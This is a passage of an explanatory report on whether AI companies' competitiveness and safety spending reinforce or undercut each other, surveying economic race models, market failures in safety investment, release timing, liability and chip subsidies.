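# AI competitiveness and safety: whether they reinforce each other, and safety prizes as policy

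## What competitiveness, safety spending and complementarity mean

Governments want their countries to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) and want AI to be safe, but they disagree about whether spending on one aim helps or harms the other. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and a day later President Trump told reporters he wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that a country cannot use AI across its economy unless the public trusts AI, which would make safeguards a condition of leading.

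Competitiveness is how well a company or country does against its rivals in building, selling and using AI. A company can lose ground while its country gains, so writers always need to specify whose competitiveness they mean. Safety investment is the money, computing power, staff or time spent on making AI systems less likely to cause harm, for instance by testing a model before release or researching how to keep it under control.

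### Complements and substitutes

Two activities are complements if doing more of one raises the return to the other, and substitutes if doing more of one lowers it. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million a year. A more capable model would raise that to $115 million, and safety work on the existing model would raise it to $104 million. The two cases below differ only in what happens when the company does both.

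| Yearly revenue, $ million | Neither | Better model only | Safety work only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 100 | 115 | 104 | 129 |
| Substitutes | 100 | 115 | 104 | 111 |

When safety work and the better model are complements, the safety work makes the model reliable enough for banks to run it on live accounts. The better model adds $15 million without the safety work and $25 million with it. The safety work adds $4 million alone and $14 million with the better model, so if it costs $5 million, the company will buy it only together with the better model. When they are substitutes, the safety work is three months of testing, during which a rival reaches the customers first. The better model adds only $7 million if the company has committed to the tests, and a company that already has the better model loses $4 million by testing it.

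Two activities can share a budget without being substitutes. A restaurant pays cooks and waiters from the same budget, yet more cooks make the waiters more useful. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, as dividing their chips among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Each chip can do only one of these jobs, so more safety research leaves fewer chips for the other two, but it could either raise or lower what those remaining chips earn.

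Complementarity isn't automatically good for safety either. If safety work raises the return to capability, a lab that spends more on safety also has more reason to build fast, and the extra speed can cancel part of the safety gain, a loss called the rebound.

### One model, one company, one country

For a single model, the question is whether safety work changes its performance. An alignment tax is any loss of performance, speed or money that comes with making a model safer. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024) point out in *Safe AI Made in the EU* that the safest generative model is one that generates nothing, so at some point making a model safer must make it less useful. Well short of that limit, safety and usefulness can improve together. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the example of hallucinations, the fabricated claims that language models present as fact.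 Reducing them makes a model both safer and a better product.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how safety spending can gain or lose a company business. Customers will pay more for a product they can recognise as safer, and unsafe products damage a company's reputation and expose it to lawsuits and burdensome rules. But safety work costs money and causes delays, and a careful company gives up revenue from products it declines to build, such as certain kinds of facial recognition.

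A safety method can affect a model's test scores and a company's competitiveness differently. It might leave every score unchanged but take four months, during which customers sign with a competitor, or it might lower the scores but help win a hospital contract. The effect also depends on which company pays for the safety work. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) imagines competing travel agencies that run customer chatbots on one supplier's language model. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers, and competition generally pushes such firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the profit of the industry as a whole. The supplier, by contrast, may invest too little because its fees recover only part of the value of a safer model. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophes.

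For a country, the question is whether safety rules would make it lose its lead. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted by the legal-affairs site Lawfare, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style regulation. Evidence that a company loses business by spending on safety would not prove him right, because a lab that slows down alone may lose its customers to another lab in the same country, which leaves the country no worse off. A common rule, which binds every competitor at once, slows the rivals too. In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than if the rule bound them all. Labs' reluctance to slow down alone is therefore poor evidence of how damaging a common rule would be.

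A national rule, though, binds only companies in that country. According to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), Amodei included this limit in his own appeal, saying the United States can slow down only to the extent that China will not catch up.

Economists also disagree about whether countries compete in the way companies do. In *Making Sense of the Competitiveness Debate*, Krugman (1996) criticised treating competition among nations like competition between corporations. A country that falls behind in one industry does not go out of business, and it can buy the foreign product. The think tank ITIF (2011) disagreed, arguing that nations do compete, above all on innovation. Krugman's view is harder to defend for AI than for cars or steel, because much of the worry about AI is military and cheap imports do not address it.

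Whether a country leads in AI also depends on how one measures it. Klaassen and McDonald give more weight to the use of AI in factories, ports and hospitals than to having the most advanced models. They cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States and other Western democracies. But they attribute Chinese trust largely to decades in which technology visibly improved daily life. This better supports the claim that trust increases adoption than the claim that safety rules increase trust.

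### How markets can reward unsafe shortcuts

According to Askell and colleagues, a market would produce the right amount of safety by itself if it worked well and if companies and customers both knew how much harm to expect from a product. The AI market departs from these conditions in several ways.

Some of the harm is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides on it. Faulty brakes, for example, endanger pedestrians as well as the person who bought the car. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by experts from many countries, gives the example of an AI system that lets people make intimate images of others without their consent. The victims bear the cost, which is not included in the product's price. Rehse, Valet and Walter conclude that AI developers bear "only a fraction" of the potential costs of safety failures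 while they capture much of the value of better capabilities.

Numbers show what a fraction does. Suppose a model carries a 1-in-100 chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. The expected loss, which is the chance multiplied by the damage, is $1 billion. If the developer bears 10% of the damage, its own expected loss is $100 million, and a developer that looks only at profit will spend at most $100 million to prevent the accident. A safeguard that costs $300 million and removes the whole risk would leave society $700 million better off, and the developer will not buy it. It would do so if someone else paid $200 million of the bill, or if the law raised its share of the damage above 30%. (The 10% is only an illustration. The assumption about profit is a harsh one too, and Askell and colleagues treat it as a worst case, since the people who run and staff these companies care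 about what their products do.)

Full legal liability does not always fix this, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the same developer is liable for all $100 billion but has only $10 billion in assets. It can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is again $100 million, which is also the most it would spend on safety. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) takes this point from the legal economist Steven Shavell and applies it to young companies that sell automated legal help, which can serve thousands of users at low cost but could not cover even a fraction of the damage from a systematic error.

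It is less clear how many of the frontier labs this applies to. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, considered whether they could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but many of the startups plausibly could not. That assessment dates from mid-2025, when some startups' revenues were already growing fast, so the number that could not pay has probably fallen. Trout came to think, with some surprise, that other distortions mattered at least as much as labs' inability to pay.

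One of those is that rivals can use safety knowledge free of charge. Trout calls the output of joint safety research "essentially a public good", meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and that its producer cannot easily keep others from using it. Suppose a research programme costs $60 million and would save each of five labs $20 million. The labs would save $100 million in total, but a lab that paid for the whole programme would recover only $20 million, so each would rather wait for another to pay. Labs do fund improvements to familiar training methods, which help their products directly. Trout expects the shortfall to be in exploratory research. An industry's reputation is also shared, so a careless firm puts the reputation of careful ones at risk. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the public and regulators turned on the American nuclear industry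 as a whole.

Buyers often cannot see how safe a product is. This can create information asymmetry, where one side of a deal knows more than the other. The economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, so owners of good cars have little reason to sell. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this argument to AI companies, which earn too little from spending on careful management if customers cannot observe it. On this account, audits and certificates help because they are costly to fake. They help less when the developer does not know how safe the product is either, and Askell and colleagues stress that complex models are hard to assess even for the people who build them.

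The rewards for being first also give labs a reason to cut safety testing. If one lab tests less to move faster, the others expect to fall behind unless they cut too. They may all finish in the same order as they would have anyway, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because all the labs would be better off if all took care, but each expects to lose if it takes care and the others do not. Economists use race models to work out how far such cuts go, and the results depend heavily on the size of the commercial reward for winning. That reward may be smaller than it looks, since a latecomer can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Drug companies also gain from speed, yet they do not keep cutting safety to outpace each other. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, lawsuits and customers penalize them when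 their drugs fail. If so, competition does much less harm by itself than in combination with the other failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar pressure on governments, which may put off safety measures if they believe other countries are not adopting comparable ones. Unlike drug companies, governments have no regulator above them to counter that pressure.

These failures affect some harms more than others. A lab that stops its chatbot from inventing refund policies gains sales because the fault annoys paying customers, but customers have no such complaint about a rare catastrophe until it happens. Trout therefore argues that competition rewards labs for fixing everyday faults and leads them to neglect disaster prevention. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. Fewer respondents chose "much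 more" when the question's examples included everyday harms such as biased decisions. The survey measures opinion and isn't direct evidence about budgets, but Trout's argument is sound enough to affect the main question. Within the same company, safety and competitiveness could be complements when safety work improves reliability and substitutes when it prevents catastrophes.

Two policies try to bring competitiveness and safety closer together. A safety prize is a reward, announced in advance, for whoever reaches a stated safety goal. The "prizes" in Gan's title are instead the commercial rewards of winning the race. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, to speed up technologies that defend people and spread power rather than those that attack people or concentrate power.

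### What each kind of evidence can show

Much of the evidence on safety investment in the AI market is still indirect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies and based its concern about underinvestment on economic theory and research on other fields.

An economic model can show that, under its assumptions, a race to the bottom is possible and what condition would reverse it, but not how strong the effect is in the world unless someone has measured the model's inputs. Gan presents the numbers in the race model as a scenario and does not claim to estimate any lab's risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same reservation about race models and experiments, and adds that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

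Experiments with people test whether they respond to incentives as assumed in the models. Experimenters can change one rule at a time, which nobody can do in a real industry. However, the players risk only small sums and, unlike company boards, do not answer to investors.

Measurements on AI models can provide the most precise evidence, but also the narrowest. They can show how a particular safety method affected a particular model's scores, but they cannot show whether customers would have noticed the difference.

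Companies' conduct shows what they gave up when safety and speed conflicted. But cause and effect are hard to establish, because a careful and successful lab may be able to afford safety work only because it succeeded first, and companies choose much of what they disclose. Comparisons between countries make this even harder, because few countries have a frontier lab, and one with strict rules may have a weak AI industry because it is short of chips, capital or electricity.

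## Models of the race: how competition changes spending on safety

Formal models of an AI race can show how much safety a company would give up to stay ahead, and how that amount depends on the number of rivals, the commercial reward for winning, and what the rivals know about each other. Nearly all of these models assume that safety work slows development, so they cannot show whether it might also win a company customers.

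### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes the race that most later models build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams never finish, so their safety levels don't matter.

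A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Among companies, e is high when the winner keeps nearly all the commercial reward.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things happen:

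- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, since the AI works with probability s in either case and e is the difference between its own success and a rival's. The gain is therefore εse/μ.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster becomes more likely by ε. The cost is ε/n.

Gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), and if this is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80% of the time. If the two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they choose complete safety.

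The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how much safety it can choose. Suppose it leads the second team by 0.3 and e is 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by dropping to just under 0.2, and would prefer that risk to losing. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, where the second team could only draw level by taking no precautions. Averaged over all possible leads, two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 cause a disaster 67% of the time instead of 50%.

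In this model, a smaller commercial reward leads to more safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the firms pledge half of those profits to causes they value as highly as their own profits, e falls from 1 to 0.5, and a firm leading by 0.3 raises its safety level from 0.3 to 0.6. The benefit shrinks if the firms care less about the causes. The promise also has to hold after one firm has won, when that firm might be powerful enough to break it.

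### Why firms might race for something they expect to lose by

The teams in the original model choose how careful to be, but they have no budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm scarce resources to divide between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Money spent on speed raises a firm's chance of getting there first, and money spent on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

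They also found that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does so, after allowing for the risk, only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

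In a hypothetical race between four firms, AGI is worth 10 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins. Even the winner has an expected loss of 12, since 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. But a firm that drops out has an expected loss of 20, because the other three could still cause a catastrophe. Staying in gives it a one-in-four chance of winning, which adds 0.25 × 0.8 × 10 = 2 and reduces its expected loss to 18. So it stays, although all four firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. This result depends on one firm's exit making little difference to the risk.

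*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating AGI as an investment that each firm can make now or later. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. In this model, the size of the catastrophe does not by itself make firms hold back, as it is supposed to do in nuclear deterrence.

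Giving each firm more resources, such as chips, always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms have room to spend on both speed and safety, but more dangerous when the number is above it. A government that taxes or rations chips could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggested combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

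Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also considered a public project that enters the race but puts safety ahead of speed. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and lead the private firms to behave more cautiously, even though it adds a competitor. The result holds only in some conditions, and it assumes that the government would stay cautious once it was in the race.

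### What a month's delay is worth

Gan uses a model of a "takeoff period" to work out how much extra safety a lab would demand before agreeing to arrive a month later. The period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its chips to put into capability research, and keeps the share for safety research fixed at 5%. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all of them.

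Delay helps in this model only because safety research continues in the meantime, so labs know more about how to control each level of capability when they reach it. But a slower takeoff also means more months of living with dangerous systems. If labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only add to the danger.

Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. Labs slow down as long as V is above a certain hurdle.

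Under a common rule, all labs arrive a month later. No lab loses ground, so the only cost is that profits come later. The hurdle is therefore r, the monthly rate at which delayed profits lose value. Gan sets r at 0.25%.

A lab that decides for itself has a higher hurdle for two reasons. It loses ground to its rivals, and it counts only part of the danger it creates. With three labs, the calculation goes as follows:

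1. A month's delay lowers the lab's chance of winning. Gan assumes that each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. With κ = 0.075, a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. When three labs are level, a month's delay costs one of them about 1.7 percentage points of its one-in-three chance.
2. That loss has to be compared with everything the lab expects to own. Part of the industry's final value goes to the winner, and each lab keeps the rest whatever happens. The winner's part, π, is 50%. The reward is then worth one and a half times what a single lab can expect to end up with, so losing 1.7 points of probability costs the lab 2.5% of its expected value.
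3. Adding the 0.25% for later profits gives 2.75%. In general the cost is r + κ(N−1)π/N, where N is the number of labs.
4. The lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, because the other two labs bear the rest. The reduction in hazard therefore has to be three times as large before the lab accepts the delay, which makes the hurdle 8.25%, or 8.3% in Gan's rounding.

In general, a racing lab accepts another month only if V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π, which comes from multiplying the cost in step 3 by N. The threshold of 8.25% is 33 times the 0.25% required under a common rule. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of it, ignoring the danger to the other labs for 0.5, and the contest for the reward for 7.5.

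| Three labs | Hurdle, % a month | Chips used for capability research | Takeoff period, months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Deciding separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | not applicable | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

These are scenario figures, not estimates. Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their chips into capability research, then chose κ to produce that result. The model produces the 69 months and the 6% from these and other assumptions. A rule that left 0.06% of chips for capability research would be close to a ban, and the calculation leaves out the labs' customers, who would wait years longer for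 better models. The last row, which shows a much smaller benefit, is probably a better guide to what a government might attempt.

The results also depend on how dangerous AI is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the racing hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. If the probability at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs put exactly half their chips into capability research, because impatience and disregard for other labs' losses already push them past that share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%, although those figures are not specifically about a takeoff at full speed.

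It is hard to say how much of the damage comes from the contest itself, because labs also ignore some of the danger their research creates, and the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every reason for speed three times the weight. If the contest is removed first, so that speed no longer affects who wins, the gap in risk between racing and a common rule shrinks by 91%. If labs already count all the danger, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65% of the gap to the contest, or 44% in the less dangerous scenario.

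Gan then considers ways to slow the race. Suppose every lab published its capability research immediately. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's work would also move all the labs forward together, so each would count the full danger it was adding. The hurdle would fall to r, as it does under a common rule. This argument for openness holds only if publication is complete and instant. A delay of a few months gives the publishing lab a lead, and private research brings the contest back. Foreign rivals can also read the findings.

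If only one lab cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their chips. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

Audits that set no limit on speed do not change the hurdle. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and outside audits, and concludes that it will not slow the race. The audits could still lower risk by making labs put more effort into safety, though the labs would offset part of that gain by going faster. The model also leaves out possible benefits of monitoring itself, such as catching a dangerous system before release.

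### Stopping when rivals can see it

The labs in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep to it. Real companies watch each other and can change course, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Racing to Ruin* whether this helps. In their model, two firms develop a technology until they decide to stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. Only development is dangerous, so the risk ends once both have stopped. Both then keep earning from what they have built.

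A firm deciding whether to continue compares how fast further work raises its profits with how much risk of disaster that work carries. If another month would raise profits by 3% and carries a 2% risk of disaster, it is worth doing. Once the monthly risk passes 3%, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too. If firms can immediately see each other stop, this is enough to end the race, because a firm that stops at that point knows its rival will do the same and does not fear being left behind. Competition still pushes the technology further than caution would recommend, up to the point where a firm would stop even if it wrongly believed that its rival was standing still.

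The outcome changes if a firm takes time to notice that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground, while the danger from the other firm's work continues. If the delay is long enough, stopping first is never worthwhile, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms carry on until a disaster occurs. If the delay is shorter, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to be second, so they stop somewhat too late.

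Whether firms stop also depends on how much they trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival might never stop, whatever the danger. When the suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster. When it is weak, two sensible firms almost always stop, and in between either outcome is possible. In that middle range, better visibility can at first make things worse. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped can wait for confirmation, and if both wait, neither stops early. Visibility helps again only when detection is very fast.

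*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh (2026) published two months later, presents a second model that adds progress in safety. Firms can now slow down, pause and resume. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top development speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while the most advanced system is above the threshold. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means advancing together exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

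Which of these is an equilibrium depends on how dangerous it is to go beyond the threshold. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which they fall with its rival's. In the simplest case, where the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, the conditions are:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are.
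- If it is above (1 − g)α, only pacing is.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and the hazard is 0.3 per unit of time. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the firms race. If it advances at nine-tenths of the maximum speed, the boundaries are 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms pace themselves. The technology is equally dangerous in both cases, but a firm gives up much less growth by waiting for safety when safety advances quickly.

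Faster safety progress therefore makes restraint more attractive to companies, which is the closest any of these models comes to treating safety and competitiveness as complements. Companies in both Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's speed up when safety research becomes more productive. Fudenberg and Koh's paced firms move exactly as fast as safety allows and stop at the threshold, while Gan's labs race faster and have no level of capability at which the danger is zero. Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety progress as given, so their result does not explain why a company would pay for it.

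If either firm stops pacing itself, both race from then on, and this threat can hold the agreement together. It works only if each firm prefers permanent pacing to permanent racing and finds out in time when the other breaks the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that use new models internally before releasing them, so that rivals learn of a breakthrough only after a lag. A longer lag lets a firm that breaks the agreement build a bigger lead. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing collapses once the lag exceeds a certain length. This suggests that requiring labs to disclose their internal models could help them slow down, even without a limit on speed. Fudenberg and Koh think both models may also describe the United States and China, where checking what the other side has built would be harder.

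### Releasing a product too early

A company can also rush the last step, when it has a finished product and must decide whether to test it before releasing it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release now, or spend a period testing and release later. A release shows everyone whether the product is safe, and a firm can withdraw it after an accident. The firm that releases first keeps a larger share of the market, for instance because its users' data improve the product or because customers find switching inconvenient.

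Suppose two firms, A and B, sell similar products in a market worth $100 million per period. There is a 30% chance that the technology is unsafe, in which case the firms selling it pay a total of $300 million in damages. The products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. Testing would reveal whether they are safe, but a firm that releases first keeps 90% of the market later. The table gives the expected profit of firm A, then firm B, over two periods.

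| Expected profit, $ million | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests first | 35, 35 | 7, 43 |
| A releases now | 43, 7 | 25, 25 |

If both firms test, they later split the market if the product is safe, which is 70% likely, so each expects $35 million. A firm that releases alone expects to lose $20 million at first (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300), but then expects $63 million from taking 90% of the market if the product is safe. Each firm does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release and end up with $25 million each, and the public bears an avoidable 30% risk of an accident.

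Similar products make this worse. A firm profits from rushing by taking customers from a rival that would otherwise have had a safe product to sell, and the rival is more likely to have one when both firms build on the same technology. Choi and colleagues think this describes AI well, since developers use similar methods. They also found cases where a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to, which they attribute to the fear of missing out.

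Competition can also make firms release too late. When testing is unreliable and the products are similar, a firm's best test is to let a rival release first and see what happens. Each firm may then wait for the other, even when their combined profits would be higher if they entered at once. As the technology becomes riskier, firms first release too early, then hold back too much, and finally release nothing in the first period, as they would if they cooperated.

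Choi and colleagues also calculated that a firm should be liable for only part of the harm it causes, because it receives only part of the benefit. If customers gain a dollar for every dollar of profit, a firm without competitors makes the right decision when it is liable for half of the damage. But correct liability does not stop two competitors from rushing. That would require a smaller first-mover advantage or less similar technologies. Governments can do little about either, so the authors see a case for regulating releases directly.

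### Where the models disagree

The models conflict on how many competitors are safest. In most of them, fewer is safer, but Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that two is the worst number and that adding more makes everyone less reckless. In a paper co-written with Bueno de Mesquita a year later, he found that more firms make the race riskier. In the earlier model, caution costs no money, and the risk depends only on the least careful firm. The more rivals there are, the less likely it is that a small cut in safety decides who wins, so firms have less reason to make one. This holds when winning is worth little compared with avoiding catastrophe. In the later model, firms pay for safety out of limited budgets, and smaller firms put a larger share of theirs into speed. The assumption of limited budgets fits frontier labs better, because they are short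 of chips and staff, and safety work uses both.

The models also differ in how information about rivals affects safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it is harmful, while in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models it is usually what makes restraint possible. Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make a single choice, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing and can react. A rule that made labs disclose whether they had paused would therefore be safer than one that only revealed how close the race was. Even the benefit of seeing rivals' actions may not last, since *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows the race during development but creates instability near the end, when one firm might break out.

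The difference between the models that matters most for policy is whether rivals slow down when one firm does. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down if the first firm can convincingly commit to doing so, and all firms can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down, do nothing or speed up.

In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, its rivals' chances of winning improve, which has two effects. The rivals have more to lose from a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to be more careful. But with three or more evenly matched labs, each rival's chance is still below one half, and in that range, as the chance rises, each extra month of lead adds more to it, which gives the rival a reason to speed up. With three labs, the first effect is stronger only if the reward for winning is more than three times what each lab keeps whether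 or not it wins. With five labs, the reward has to be more than fifteen times that amount. Gan's main scenario is exactly at the threshold, so a small slowdown by one lab does not change its rivals' behavior. With only two labs, the rival always slows down a little. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that being first is enormously valuable, and under that assumption Gan's model would also predict that restraint spreads.

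In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, whether a leading firm slows down depends less on the reward than on what firms expect of each other. In the model's middle range, the rival of a leader that slows down may catch up and then pace itself too, or it may never stop racing. Both outcomes are possible with the same technology, profits and danger. In one example, a leader that slows down against a rival that never stops racing earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout, but that is enough to make it race. A lab's willingness to slow down first therefore depends on whether it believes the others will follow, and a common rule would settle that question for all of them.

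## Models of safety that is subsidised, rewarded or demanded by customers

In most race models, safety work slows a company down and nobody compensates it. In reality, a government could subsidise safety work, other developers could reward it, and customers could pay more for a safer product. Models of these cases suggest that outside support often helps, but that it can backfire when companies use it to go faster or leave the safety work to someone else.

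### Cheaper computing power

Labs need chips for safety research as well as for building better models, so a government might hope that cheaper chips would make AI safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examined this with a model in which firms buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance raises a firm's chance of winning the race. Safety raises the odds that the firm avoids a disaster, which would hurt every firm. Three numbers describe the technology:

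- β is how fast performance grows with the computing power a firm puts into it. Using X units makes performance proportional to X^β.
- α is how fast the odds of avoiding a disaster grow with the computing power a firm puts into safety.
- θ is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance p rises. Higher performance divides the odds by p^θ, so θ measures the alignment tax.

If two identical firms pay the same price for chips, cheaper chips make the race safer when θ is below α/β and more dangerous when θ is above it.

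Suppose α and β are both 0.5, which puts the boundary at θ = 1, and a firm's odds of avoiding a disaster are 9 to 1. Chips then become so cheap that the firm uses four times as many for performance and four times as many for safety. Its performance doubles. The extra safety work doubles its odds of avoiding a disaster, but the higher performance divides them by 2^θ. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to 12.7 to 1, and the risk of disaster falls from 10% to 7%. If θ is 2, the odds worsen to 4.5 to 1, and the risk rises to 18%.

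A chip subsidy therefore helps only if safety keeps up with performance. Jensen and colleagues noted that far less research exists on how safety grows with computing power than on how performance does, so nobody could say with confidence whether AI meets this condition. They checked that each of their claims held by solving the model by computer for many combinations of values, but did not prove the claims algebraically.

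A government could instead subsidise only the chips that labs use for safety research. But a lab that receives subsidised chips can move its own chips from safety to capability research, unless someone checks how many it uses for safety in total.

### Which company to subsidise

A subsidy for a single firm changes its lead as well as its costs. A modest subsidy may increase the risk of disaster, but a very large one moves the risk towards zero. If the firm gets chips almost free, its rivals can hardly compete, so it can stop putting performance first. This assumes that the firm wants better performance only in order to win. A firm that valued having advanced AI sooner for its own sake would keep pursuing performance.

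Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* makes the related argument that a more powerful developer will spend more on safety if each further gain in capability is worth less to it than the last. The effect is weakened because companies learn from each other's products and hire each other's staff, so a lead in capability does not last.

A government with a modest subsidy to give has to choose which firm receives it. Jensen and colleagues considered two firms, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same chips, and a subsidy that halves the price of chips for one of them. When the alignment tax is fairly high, helping the more productive firm is safer, because a firm with a bigger lead is under less pressure to cut corners than firms that are evenly matched. When the tax is very high, it is best to subsidise neither. When the tax is low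 and either firm could cause a disaster, helping the weaker firm is safer, because both are willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the weaker one to cut corners.

In this model, helping the more careful firm is often the wrong policy for a government. Jensen and colleagues first treated a firm as careful if it believed that safety was hard to achieve. Helping that firm is safer if its rival believes that safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster, but helping the less careful firm may be better if their beliefs are closer.

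They then treated a firm as careful if it expected to lose more from a disaster. Subsidising the less careful firm was again often safer. That firm reacts more strongly to competition, so it spends less on safety when a careful rival is subsidised and more when it receives the subsidy itself. The careful firm gives up less safety when it falls behind. A programme that gave chips to whichever lab had the best safety record could therefore make that lab's rivals more reckless.

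### Rewards and punishments among developers

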